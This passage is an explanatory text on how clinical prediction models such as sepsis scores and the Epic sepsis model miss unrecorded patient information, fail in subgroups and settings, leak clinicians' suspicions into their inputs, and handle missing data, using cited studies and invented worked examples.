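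On the invented ward, a patient may have declined intensive care. This hardly changes the risk of sepsis in the next 12 hours, but it changes how staff should respond to an alert. The decision may be recorded in a scanned form or a note, or known only to the family and one nurse.

### Pneumonia, asthma and treatment

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana and colleagues report that one of the project's methods, which produced readable rules, found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with a history of asthma directly to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. According to *Intelligible Machine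 Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors suggested a further reason: people with asthma watch their breathing and probably seek help sooner.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients. The networks had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could inspect them to see what else they had learned. The project used logistic regression instead, in which a person could correct the weight for asthma by hand.

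When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a modern readable model to the pneumonia records, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains those results too. The readable model drew attention to an odd input, but doctors had to identify the unrecorded variable because none of the model's 46 inputs showed who had gone to intensive care.

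The averaging formula applies to treatment. Suppose 95% of pneumonia patients with asthma receive intensive care and 5% of those die, while 25% of those who don't receive it die (invented figures). The average risk is (0.95 × 5%) + (0.05 × 25%), or 6%. This looks reassuring because 10.86% of all the pneumonia patients in the real records died. But the average is low because most of the patients with asthma received intensive care, and a hospital that sends them home because of the low figure withholds that care.

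The 25% also does not show what would happen to these patients at home. The formula groups patients by the treatment they received, but doctors had reasons for giving it, so the few who did not get intensive care may have been the mildest cases. If so, the figure for the others without it would be even higher.

Adding treatment to the inputs doesn't remove this problem. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PREDICT, a model of heart and circulatory disease built on data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. PREDICT estimates a five-year risk of 15% for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine. Changing the entry for the medicine to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%, but she should not stop taking it. People on the medicine tend to have had high blood pressure before, and the model has no input for that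 earlier diagnosis.

A model that does not account for treatment predicts risk "under current care", as van Geloven and colleagues put it. They apply this to QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to offer statins to lower cholesterol. Some people in its training data started statins during the ten years of follow-up. A patient's predicted risk may therefore be low because similar people later took statins, and the patient's risk without statins could be higher.

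Whether this matters depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) calls the original pneumonia model good for health insurers, who can take usual care for granted, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts death in hospital. The team had agreed to use it to start early conversations about the goals of care. Then someone asked whether it could also decide who should go to intensive care. The team recognized from the asthma case that patients might have a low predicted risk because people like them had received intensive care.

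The ward sepsis score needs a similar entry. Some patients in its training data were already on antibiotics, which may have prevented sepsis, so a low score is a poor reason to stop antibiotics.

### When acting on a score changes later records

Once staff act on a score, it affects treatment, which in turn affects the records developers use to check or rebuild the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes self-fulfilling loops from self-negating ones. In its example of a self-fulfilling loop, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so the team provides supportive care instead of life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

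A model can do this kind of harm and still appear accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth, and reserves the treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it helped, and they now die sooner. This widens the gap in survival between the two groups, so the model still ranks patients well, or even better than before.

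The ward sepsis score could have the opposite problem. It flags 133 patients, of whom 33 go on to develop sepsis. Suppose staff respond to the alerts with early antibiotics and prevent 11 of those cases (an invented figure). The positive predictive value falls from 25% to 17%, because only 22 of the 133 now develop sepsis. Sensitivity falls from 66% to 56%, or 22 of 39. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) warns of such loops, in which successful treatment is counted as model error. If the developer then retrained the score on these records, the new version would underestimate the danger of the same signs.

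Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has been useless for decisions. Its predictions match the outcome rates in both periods, so those rates must be the same, which means using the model changed nothing. Their proof that a model can cause harm while still ranking patients well assumes a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. It shows that such harm is possible, but not how common it is.

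One model can also affect another. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports on a study by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, who found that using models to adjust care can alter the assumptions behind those models and others, often for the worse. The ward's list should therefore include any other alerts that were already prompting treatment when the developer collected the training data.

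### Interviews and chart review

Interviews are the main way to find facts that nobody writes down, and they will probably produce more if the interviewer asks about particular patients. A nurse asked what the score leaves out may answer "the whole picture", but she can say what she noticed about the last patient for whom she called a doctor without an alert. It also helps to ask about alerts that staff dismissed, since an unrecorded fact can make a score too high. The Brisbane clinicians, for example, described patients whose chronic lung disease keeps their oxygen low.

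People remember striking cases best, so the hospital also needs counts, which can come from patients' charts. Shashikumar and colleagues had two clinicians read the records of 50 patients for whom their system had raised a false alarm and decide whether there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection at the time. One said yes for 31 patients and the other for 32, and they agreed on 31. Most of these false alarms were therefore for patients who may have needed attention.

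The same method works for missed cases if reviewers consider only what staff could have known at the time and have a comparison group. In the invented example, 90 of every 1,000 patients with a score of 9% develop sepsis, and 18 of those 90 (20%) take a beta blocker. Of the 910 who do not develop sepsis, 82 (9%) take one. This difference is the evidence of a gap in the model's information, and a reviewer who read only the missed cases would miss it.

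The ward score misses 17 patients in every 1,000. If a fifth of those 17 took beta blockers, that would be three or four people, too few to rule out chance. Software may help reviewers cover more charts. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract signs and symptoms from the admission notes of 104,248 patients, about as accurately as physicians.

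### Testing whether clinicians know something more

A hospital can also test statistically whether its clinicians have useful information beyond the model's inputs. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) developed such a test and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The score has no input for blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

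The test matches pairs of patients who are identical on all nine facts. It then randomly swaps the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge within each pair and checks whether the decisions fit the outcomes better or worse. If the doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine facts, a swap is as likely to improve the fit as to worsen it.

A swap makes a difference only when the two patients had different decisions and different outcomes, which was true of 23 of the 500 pairs. In 21 of them, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to need urgent treatment, return to hospital or die, and had sent home the one who did not. In the other two, they did the reverse. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

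The doctors had this extra information, but a simple rule was still more accurate overall. Their decisions were right for 55% of patients, whereas admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60%, with almost the same sensitivity (98%, against 99% for the doctors). A hospital that compared only accuracy might wrongly conclude that the doctors had nothing to add.

The test does not identify the extra information, which might be the patient's use of blood thinners, something the patient said, or the look of someone about to faint. Identifying it requires interviews and charts. The test also needs many patients with matching inputs, and such patients are hard to find when a model has dozens of inputs. Alur and colleagues note that one can match patients on the model's prediction instead. On the invented ward, that would mean pairing patients with the same score and checking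 whether the nurses' level of worry differs between those who develop sepsis and those who don't.

A further limit, which matters more on the ward, is that the test assumes clinicians' decisions do not change the outcome. If a worried nurse gets antibiotics started and they prevent sepsis, the test counts her worry as a mistake. Asking nurses to record how worried they are before anyone acts would not solve this, because the treatment would still follow.

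### Ranking the gaps

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that such tests measure the wrong thing, because extra information improves a decision only if it moves the patient across the threshold for action. They prove that the value of consulting a clinician equals the average loss from keeping the model's action rather than taking the best action given what the clinician knows. If nothing the clinician might say could change the best action, that value is zero, however much the information improves the prediction.

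This gives a way to rank the gaps on the ward. A threshold of 15% implies that catching one case of sepsis is worth 85/15, or about 5.7, false alarms. If staff knew who took beta blockers, they could respond to all 100 such patients in every 1,000 with a score of 9%. They would catch 18 cases, worth 102 false alarms, and respond to 82 false alarms, for a net gain equivalent to avoiding 20 false alarms. The table compares this gap with two others, each considered separately.

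| Unrecorded fact (invented figures, patients with a score of 9%) | Share of patients | Risk with it | Risk without it | Net gain per 1,000 patients, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family reports a sudden change | 2% | 40% | 8.4% | 33 |
| Takes a beta blocker | 10% | 18% | 8% | 20 |
| Recent operation | 30% | 13% | 7.3% | 0 |

The recent operation is the most common of the three, but knowing about it doesn't change any decision because a 13% risk is still below the threshold. The family's report is rare but comes first because it changes the patient's estimated risk so much. A hospital will seldom have figures this exact, but rough estimates from chart review may be enough to tell which gaps often change decisions and which almost never do.

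The ranking depends on the patient's score and the threshold. A recent operation could matter a lot for someone with a score of 13%. If the ward raised its threshold to 20%, beta blockers would no longer change the decision for patients at 9%. Shah and colleagues found a similar effect when they paired a chest X-ray model with five radiologists, each looking for five conditions. At a threshold of one half, the radiologists' readings that most improved the prediction also tended to most improve the decision (average correlation 0.48). At a threshold of five sixths, the reading never changed the best action in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition.

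The method assumes that the extra information doesn't change the harms and benefits of each action, but the patient's wishes do change them. If someone has declined intensive care, the risk of sepsis may stay at 20%, but the right response is different. A ranking based only on changes in risk would put this fact at the bottom, so the hospital should consider patients' wishes separately.

### Lists that fit any model

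The most common fault in these lists is probably vagueness. "The score may not reflect all relevant clinical factors" is true of every clinical prediction model. A quick check is to put another model's name in the sentence. If it is still true, the nurse learns nothing specific about this score from it. A useful entry gives the missing fact, the patients it concerns and the direction of the error. For example, the ward sepsis score does not receive medication data, so it may be too low for a patient on a beta blocker whose pulse is normal.

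An entry can also be specific but wrong, often because someone copied it from another model's list. The entry on beta blockers, for example, may not apply to COMPOSER or to the version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, because both receive data on medicines. The hospital would have to check which medicines each model's data include and whether the model still underestimates the risk for patients taking beta blockers.

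Other entries are true but add little, because the model gets most of the same information from another input, as it did with smoking and high blood pressure in the kidney disease simulation. A fact belongs on the list if patients with the same score have different risks depending on that fact. If smokers and non-smokers with the same score develop the disease equally often, smoking can come off the list.

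## Finding how the model fails and where caution is warranted

A list of unrecorded facts can suggest where a score may go wrong but not how often, and some failures have other causes. The hospital has to examine the score's results to find them. It can compare performance across patient groups, wards, hospitals and periods, then repeat the comparison using only predictions made before staff suspected the condition. It should also check the effects of new equipment, coding and practice, look for inputs that predict the outcome by accident, and check whether staff use the score for purposes it wasn't built for. Researchers have done much of this work on the Epic sepsis model, whose first version performed far worse in outside tests than its developer had reported.

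### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, a report in Healthcare Innovation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays.

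Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63. Its fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed* in Becker's Hospital Review. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the 843 cases it caught, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

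Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the gap between Epic's results and the study's came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but considers its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues cite outside evaluations of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

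These figures no longer apply to hospitals that have moved to the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first in August 2025. In a 2026 evaluation, Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients in four health systems. The first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second 0.82 to 0.92. When each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 7% and 14% of the patients flagged by the first had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the second. A hospital needs to know which version it runs before copying published figures into a disclosure.

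### Patient groups

Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version at three hospitals near Boston. They used Epic's standard model with a threshold of 25 and no local training. Their results by age show why one measure is not enough.

| Second Epic model, by age | Under 34 | 34–69 | Over 69 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 54 | 445 | 550 | 1,049 |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
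| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 58.9% | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Share of patients without sepsis whom the model flags | 0.8% | 8.9% | 32.2% | 12.4% |

The model misses almost two thirds of sepsis cases in the youngest patients, even though its AUC is highest in that group. This happens because a young adult with sepsis may score higher than other young adults and still not reach the alert threshold of 25. In the oldest group, the model catches more cases but flags nearly a third of the patients who don't have sepsis. Nurses should therefore be wary of relying on the absence of an alert in a young adult. In the oldest patients, the main problem is false alarms.

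An audit that compares only AUCs can overlook such a difference. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked the second version by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and reported each group's sepsis rate, typical scores and AUC. They found no group in which the model did much better or worse than expected from the group's sepsis rate. This is reassuring about how the model ranks patients by risk, but it doesn't show whether one threshold misses more cases in some groups than in others.

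### Wards, hospitals and hours

A model's high overall AUC can come mostly from patients whom ward staff never see. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 across all encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Sepsis was rare in these visits, and it is easy to rank a patient with sepsis above someone with a sprained ankle. The threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was also higher for patients admitted from the emergency department (18) than for all encounters (9).

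A model's inputs can be less informative on some wards than on others. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services in one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. In some services, white cell count and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so small services would show fewer significant associations even if the variables were equally informative there. Scores with fixed rules performed worse where their inputs were less informative, while the performance of machine learning models varied less.

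A threshold from one hospital may not suit another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong, Currey and colleagues had to set the second Epic model's threshold at 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each health system had tuned the model on its own records. The model performed worse at the two large referral centres than at the systems that included community or safety-net hospitals. The researchers think it is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital. If so, it would work less well on general wards than in emergency departments.

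The alert rate can also depend on the hour of the stay. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Early false alarms were common in patients who later developed sepsis, so silencing hid alerts in the hours when they would have been useful. A hospital that silences alerts should measure the score's performance with silencing switched on.

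### Before clinicians suspect sepsis

An alert adds little if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in the first Epic model, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The study treated four actions as signs that staff suspected sepsis: giving intravenous fluids, giving antibiotics, taking a blood culture, and measuring lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff took at least one of these actions before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

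They then measured the model three times, each time discarding later predictions.

| Predictions of the first Epic model that count | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The results in the first row look excellent, but they include predictions made after sepsis had begun. In the last row, where an alert could give staff new information, the model ranked patients no better than chance and detected one in five cases.

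The last AUC may slightly understate the model's performance because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours and so may have had many more chances to get a high score. Even so, the sensitivity of 20% is a serious failure for a model meant to give early warning.

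The second version seems to do much better on this test. Wong, Currey and colleagues discarded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues discarded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, using the sepsis definition on which they had trained the model. But it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut off predictions at the first lactate order. This matters because lactate was the earliest sign of suspicion in 47.1% of the Michigan sepsis cases. The four-system study found no comparable drop at lactate orders, so a hospital would have to check its own records to learn which result applies there.

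The amount of warning is also uncertain. Among the cases the second version caught before clinicians acted, its median lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems. These figures exclude cases in which clinicians acted first, so they don't show that the model is usually ahead.

Even the official start of sepsis may be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models learn to predict. Someone reading a case for a survey has fewer distractions than a doctor on a ward, so 7.0 hours probably overstates the gap in practice. Still, a model can predict sepsis several hours "early" and alert staff after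 a careful clinician would have acted.

### New equipment, coding and practice

A model can get worse without being altered if the patients or the data change, a problem called dataset shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, followed the first Epic model through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Between three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first case, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

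Cancelled operations explain some of this, because they kept healthier patients out of the hospitals. But even if every missing patient had been one who never triggered an alert, the share would have risen to only 14%. The remaining patients must also have received higher risk scores. The study did not measure accuracy, so many of the additional alerts may have been correct. Nurses at the University of Michigan still found the alerts too frequent, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. Staff were also responding to alerts with procedures designed for bacterial sepsis, which may not have suited patients with a virus.

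Equipment can distort an input for everyone or only for some patients. Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, cite oxygen probes that perform poorly on dark skin. A model that relies on such a probe inherits its errors. Replacing a device can also introduce an error. Suppose the invented ward buys thermometers that read 0.3°C lower than the old ones, and that near the alert threshold each 0.1°C changes the predicted risk by one percentage point. A patient who would have scored 17% now scores 14%, and no alert appears. Because the cause and direction of this error are known, staff can be told exactly what to look for until someone corrects the readings.

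A change in coding or definitions can alter a model's measured performance even when its predictions stay the same. Using the same scores, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.94 with the sepsis definition used for American hospital quality reports, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, and 0.85 with the definition used for public health surveillance. If a hospital switches definitions between two audits, it may report an improvement or decline that did not occur.

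The hospital can catch many of these problems by keeping a dated log of new devices, laboratory methods, record software and treatment protocols. After each change, it can compare every input's average, spread and share of missing values with those from before. A jump in recorded temperatures may be visible within days, while a fall in the model's sensitivity can take months to confirm because sepsis cases accumulate slowly.

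### Accidental signals

Sometimes a model predicts well because an input reveals what clinicians already think. The first Epic model's predictors included antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they suspect infection. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. A model that depends on such inputs will give low scores to patients clinicians aren't worried about yet, including those who most need an alert.

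Kamran and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions depended on doctors' suspicions by counting only the predictions made before a given type of order. The AUC was 0.61 before orders for fluids but 0.53 before orders for blood cultures, which doctors may request when they strongly suspect sepsis. This suggests that the predictions did depend on them, but the lower AUC could also reflect having less information of any kind early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria.

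To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. When they counted only predictions made before clinical suspicion, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting earlier is evidently harder for any model, and that may account for more than half of the Epic model's decline. The rest of the decline is consistent with the Epic model relying on clinicians' orders.

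The second version still uses medicines and procedures as inputs, so a hospital should repeat the test rather than assume the problem is gone. The ward sepsis score does not use medicines, but it does use blood tests. If having a lactate result raises the score whatever its value, the score may underestimate the risk of a patient when nobody has ordered a lactate test.

Clinicians' behaviour affects the recorded outcome as well as the model's inputs. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis under Sepsis-3 only if the patient had an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated would therefore count as not having it. If the model gave that patient a low score, the study would record a correct prediction. Such evaluations may undercount missed cases, which is a reason to review the charts of some patients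 who died or went to intensive care without a sepsis diagnosis.

### Uses the model was not built for

A model that predicts one thing accurately can mislead people who use it to decide something else. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an algorithm that used past healthcare spending as a stand-in for health needs. This further disadvantaged Black patients, because spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. Checking whether the algorithm predicted spending correctly would not have revealed the harm. The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk would have a similar problem if clinicians used it to decide whom to send home.

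The period a prediction covers can also limit its use. The second Epic model produces 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurs within the next 12 hours, but 4 to 8 for each case that occurs at any time in the rest of the stay. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest the longer period suits decisions such as adding a patient to a watch list. The same figures give much weaker support for starting antibiotics at once.

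The hospital can look for unintended uses by asking staff what they did after the last few alerts and the last few low scores. On the invented ward, a bed manager might start using the sepsis score to decide who can leave intensive care. The score was not designed to predict whether someone can manage without intensive care, and patients there may have low scores because of treatment they would lose by leaving.

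### Turning a finding into a caution setting

A warning to use a model with caution in a particular setting should include the kind of evidence it is based on. "Use with care in pregnancy" could mean that the score fails in pregnant patients or that nobody has tested it in them, and staff should respond differently in each case.

| Category | What the hospital knows | Example from the second Epic model |
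|---|---|---|
| Known to do worse | Enough cases show a real difference | Intensive care at Mass General Brigham, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.90 in the emergency departments |
| Not tested | There are no cases, or too few to judge | Obstetric admissions at Mass General Brigham, with one sepsis case among 1,397 |
| Do not use | The score is unreliable or answers a different question, and following it could cause harm | The first hour of care without a blood count |

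A statement that a model is "known to do worse" needs to describe the error, since staff respond differently to missed cases and false alarms. The cause is worth finding too. Dutta and colleagues think the model ranks intensive care patients less well because nearly all of them are very ill, so they differ less from one another. Clinicians in Brisbane told Blythe and colleagues about a more specific cause of some misleading scores there. Blood pressure can stay low for four to eight hours while treatment for septic shock takes effect. The score cannot take into account that staff expect this, but a nurse at the bedside can recognise when it is misleading for this reason.

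If a score has not been tested in a group of patients, clinicians cannot know whether it works in that group. In the obstetric group, the model's AUC was 0.80 by one definition of sepsis and 0.04 by another, and each figure rested on a single case. The published confidence intervals extended only one or two points on either side because the method used to calculate them resampled the same few data. A reader who saw only the 0.80 and its narrow interval might mistake it for solid evidence.

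A "Do not use" warning is a decision as well as a finding. The clinical lead or safety committee has to weigh the harm of a wrong score against the benefit lost by not having a correct one. They don't always need statistics for this. For example, they can rule out the bed manager's use of the sepsis score without first counting deaths among patients discharged from intensive care.

### The dialysis example

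Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the ward sepsis score misses sepsis more often in patients on dialysis, whose kidney failure keeps many blood test results abnormal. The score's overall sensitivity is 66%. In the records of 20 dialysis patients who developed sepsis, it caught 10 cases, or 50%. All these figures are invented.

The difference of 16 percentage points looks worrying, but 20 cases are very few. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true sensitivities that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which behaves well in small samples, is

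(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of sepsis cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Patients without sepsis don't enter the formula, so a hospital with thousands of dialysis patients may still have very little evidence about sensitivity.

| Dialysis patients with sepsis (invented figures) | Caught by the score | Sensitivity | 95% interval | What the disclosure can say |
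|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% | about 30% to 70% | Too few cases to tell how well the score works |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | about 43% to 57% | The score misses about half of sepsis cases |

With 20 cases, the score might catch fewer than a third of dialysis patients with sepsis, or it might do as well as it does in everyone else. The disclosure should therefore list dialysis as "not tested" and give the number of cases. It would be wrong to say that the score misses half of these patients, or to present "no significant difference" as good news. With 200 cases, the whole interval lies below 66%, so the hospital can move dialysis to "known to do worse", provided it measured the 66% on far more cases.

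Collecting 200 sepsis cases among dialysis patients may be hard. If dialysis patients make up 4% of sepsis cases, the 1,000 ward patients in the running example would include only two such cases. Finding 20 would take 10,000 ward patients, and finding 200 would take 100,000. Most hospitals would need several years of records, or help from other hospitals that use the same score.

The formula also applies to the young adults in the Boston study. The Epic model caught 19 of 54 cases, which gives an interval of about 24% to 49%. The whole interval is well below the overall 62%, so even this small group provides fairly good evidence that the model missed a larger share of cases among young adults at those hospitals.

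### False alarms about the model

Anyone who tests enough groups will find one in which the model seems to fail. Suppose the ward sepsis score works equally well for everyone, and the hospital tests 20 groups with 95% intervals. Each group has about a 2.5% chance of looking worse by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. This figure is approximate because real groups overlap. A false caution takes up space on the screen and leads staff to doubt the score for patients in whom it works.

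Naming the groups before looking at the results removes much of the problem. The hospital can choose groups where it has reason to expect trouble, such as dialysis patients, whose blood tests are abnormal, or groups that clinicians mentioned in interviews. If someone later notices that the score did badly in a group that wasn't named in advance, the hospital should treat this as an idea to test rather than a finding.

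Requiring a minimum number of cases prevents the most erratic results. When sensitivity is near 50%, about 100 sepsis cases give a confidence interval of ten percentage points either side. The minimum has to apply to each group. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sample size they needed before analysing almost 200,000 encounters, and still had only one obstetric case. Groups below the minimum should stay on the list as "not tested", because dropping them would hide the groups we know least about.

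The best safeguard is to repeat the test on new patients. If the model works properly in all 20 groups, the chance that at least one group looks worse by luck in two separate sets of records is only about 1%. Repeating the test takes time, though, and a real failure can harm patients in the meantime. If the possible harm is serious, the hospital can issue a provisional caution with the number of cases it is based on and a date for the next test.

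The result for young adults in Boston is worth checking in other data. It came from one health system and from a model without local training, so it may not hold elsewhere. Wong, Currey and colleagues had 7,401 sepsis cases in four systems, probably including a few hundred adults under 34. Publishing the sensitivity for that group would do much to show whether other hospitals should display the warning.

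## Flagging missing and unusual data for the individual patient

A score that works well for a group of similar patients can still be wrong for one of them if some of that patient's inputs are missing, old or mistyped. Missing inputs are normal in hospital records because staff order a blood test only when they see a reason to. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) used the public records of 40,336 intensive care patients in two American hospital systems. In those records, 25 of the 26 laboratory variables were missing from more than 90% of patient-hours. Records from general wards probably have even more gaps, since staff there take fewer measurements.

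When a patient's data are missing, a model that produces a score every hour must fill in a typical value, carry the last result forward, treat the absence as information, or withhold the score. A clinician who sees only the final number cannot tell which it did.

### What the software does with a gap

Filling in a missing value is called imputation, and the simplest version uses the average from the patients whose data were used to build the model. According to *Missing data and prediction*, this works only for the average individual. The score also looks the same on the screen as it would with a real result, so clinicians may mistake the guess for a measurement.

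A better guess at a missing value draws on the patient's other data. For example, low blood pressure makes a high lactate more likely. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* recommends this over dropping the variable or using its overall average. In its example, the model's software calculated the risk of postoperative nausea and vomiting while the patient was under anaesthetic, when the doctor could no longer fill in missing answers. However, Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues (2020) note in *Real-time handling of Missing Predictor Values* that such methods often need immediate access to data from similar patients, which makes them hard to use in routine care. Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, propose switching to a smaller version of the model that does not need the missing inputs.

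Carrying the last result forward hides its age. A lactate of 4 from yesterday evening may be a poor guide to the patient this morning. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, reduces the influence of old results. As Shashikumar and colleagues describe, it keeps the last value but multiplies its distance from the average by a weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + e^(α²h/24))

Here h is the number of hours since the measurement, and α is a number the model learns for each variable. A new result has a weight of 1. If α is 1, the weight falls to 0.88 after 6 hours and 0.54 after 24, so an abnormal result fades gradually towards the average. If there is no earlier result, the software fills in the average from the start.

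A model can also use the fact that a value is missing. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes a sepsis model whose inputs include a patient's highest lactate in the first three hours. It replaces any missing value with −9999. No laboratory could report that number, so the model can learn that untested patients differ from tested ones. This often improves predictions, but the score then partly reflects how worried the doctors were. If a busy night team has no time to order the test, the score falls for no medical reason. COMPOSER's developers limited how much it could learn from how often staff take measurements, because this varies between hospitals.

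Software often treats implausible values as missing. It may discard a mistyped breathing rate, for example, and fill in an average. This keeps the error from distorting the score, but it also removes the long bar on the explanation chart that would have exposed the mistake. A nurse could correct the entry in seconds if the screen showed the rejected value.

### Similar accuracy, different patients

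The way missing data are handled affects which patients get alerts, even when the model's accuracy barely changes. Siddappa and colleagues tested nine ways of filling gaps and a tenth condition in which the model handled the gaps itself. They trained the same type of model on each version of the data, then flagged the 10% of 12,101 test patients with the highest predicted risks.

Eight of the methods estimate missing values from averages or from the patient's other data. In 22 of the 28 pairs of these methods, the difference in AUC could not be distinguished from chance, yet the two methods disagreed on 14% to 32% of the patients they flagged. Carrying the last value forward had the highest AUC, at 0.82, but disagreed with each of the eight on about 40% of flagged patients.

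Most of these differences were in which patients received false alarms, so the number of sepsis cases caught changed little. It is less clear whether carrying values forward is better. The method may preserve a true warning sign between tests, or it may keep repeating an abnormal result after the patient has recovered. The alerts that only this method produced tended to come late. When they came before sepsis began, the median warning was five hours, compared with 22 to 26 hours for patients whom another method also flagged.

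The study used past records, so it shows that these choices change which patients are flagged, but not whether they change anyone's care. It still gives hospitals a reason to compare the lists of flagged patients before and after a supplier changes how its software fills in missing data, even if the AUC stays the same.

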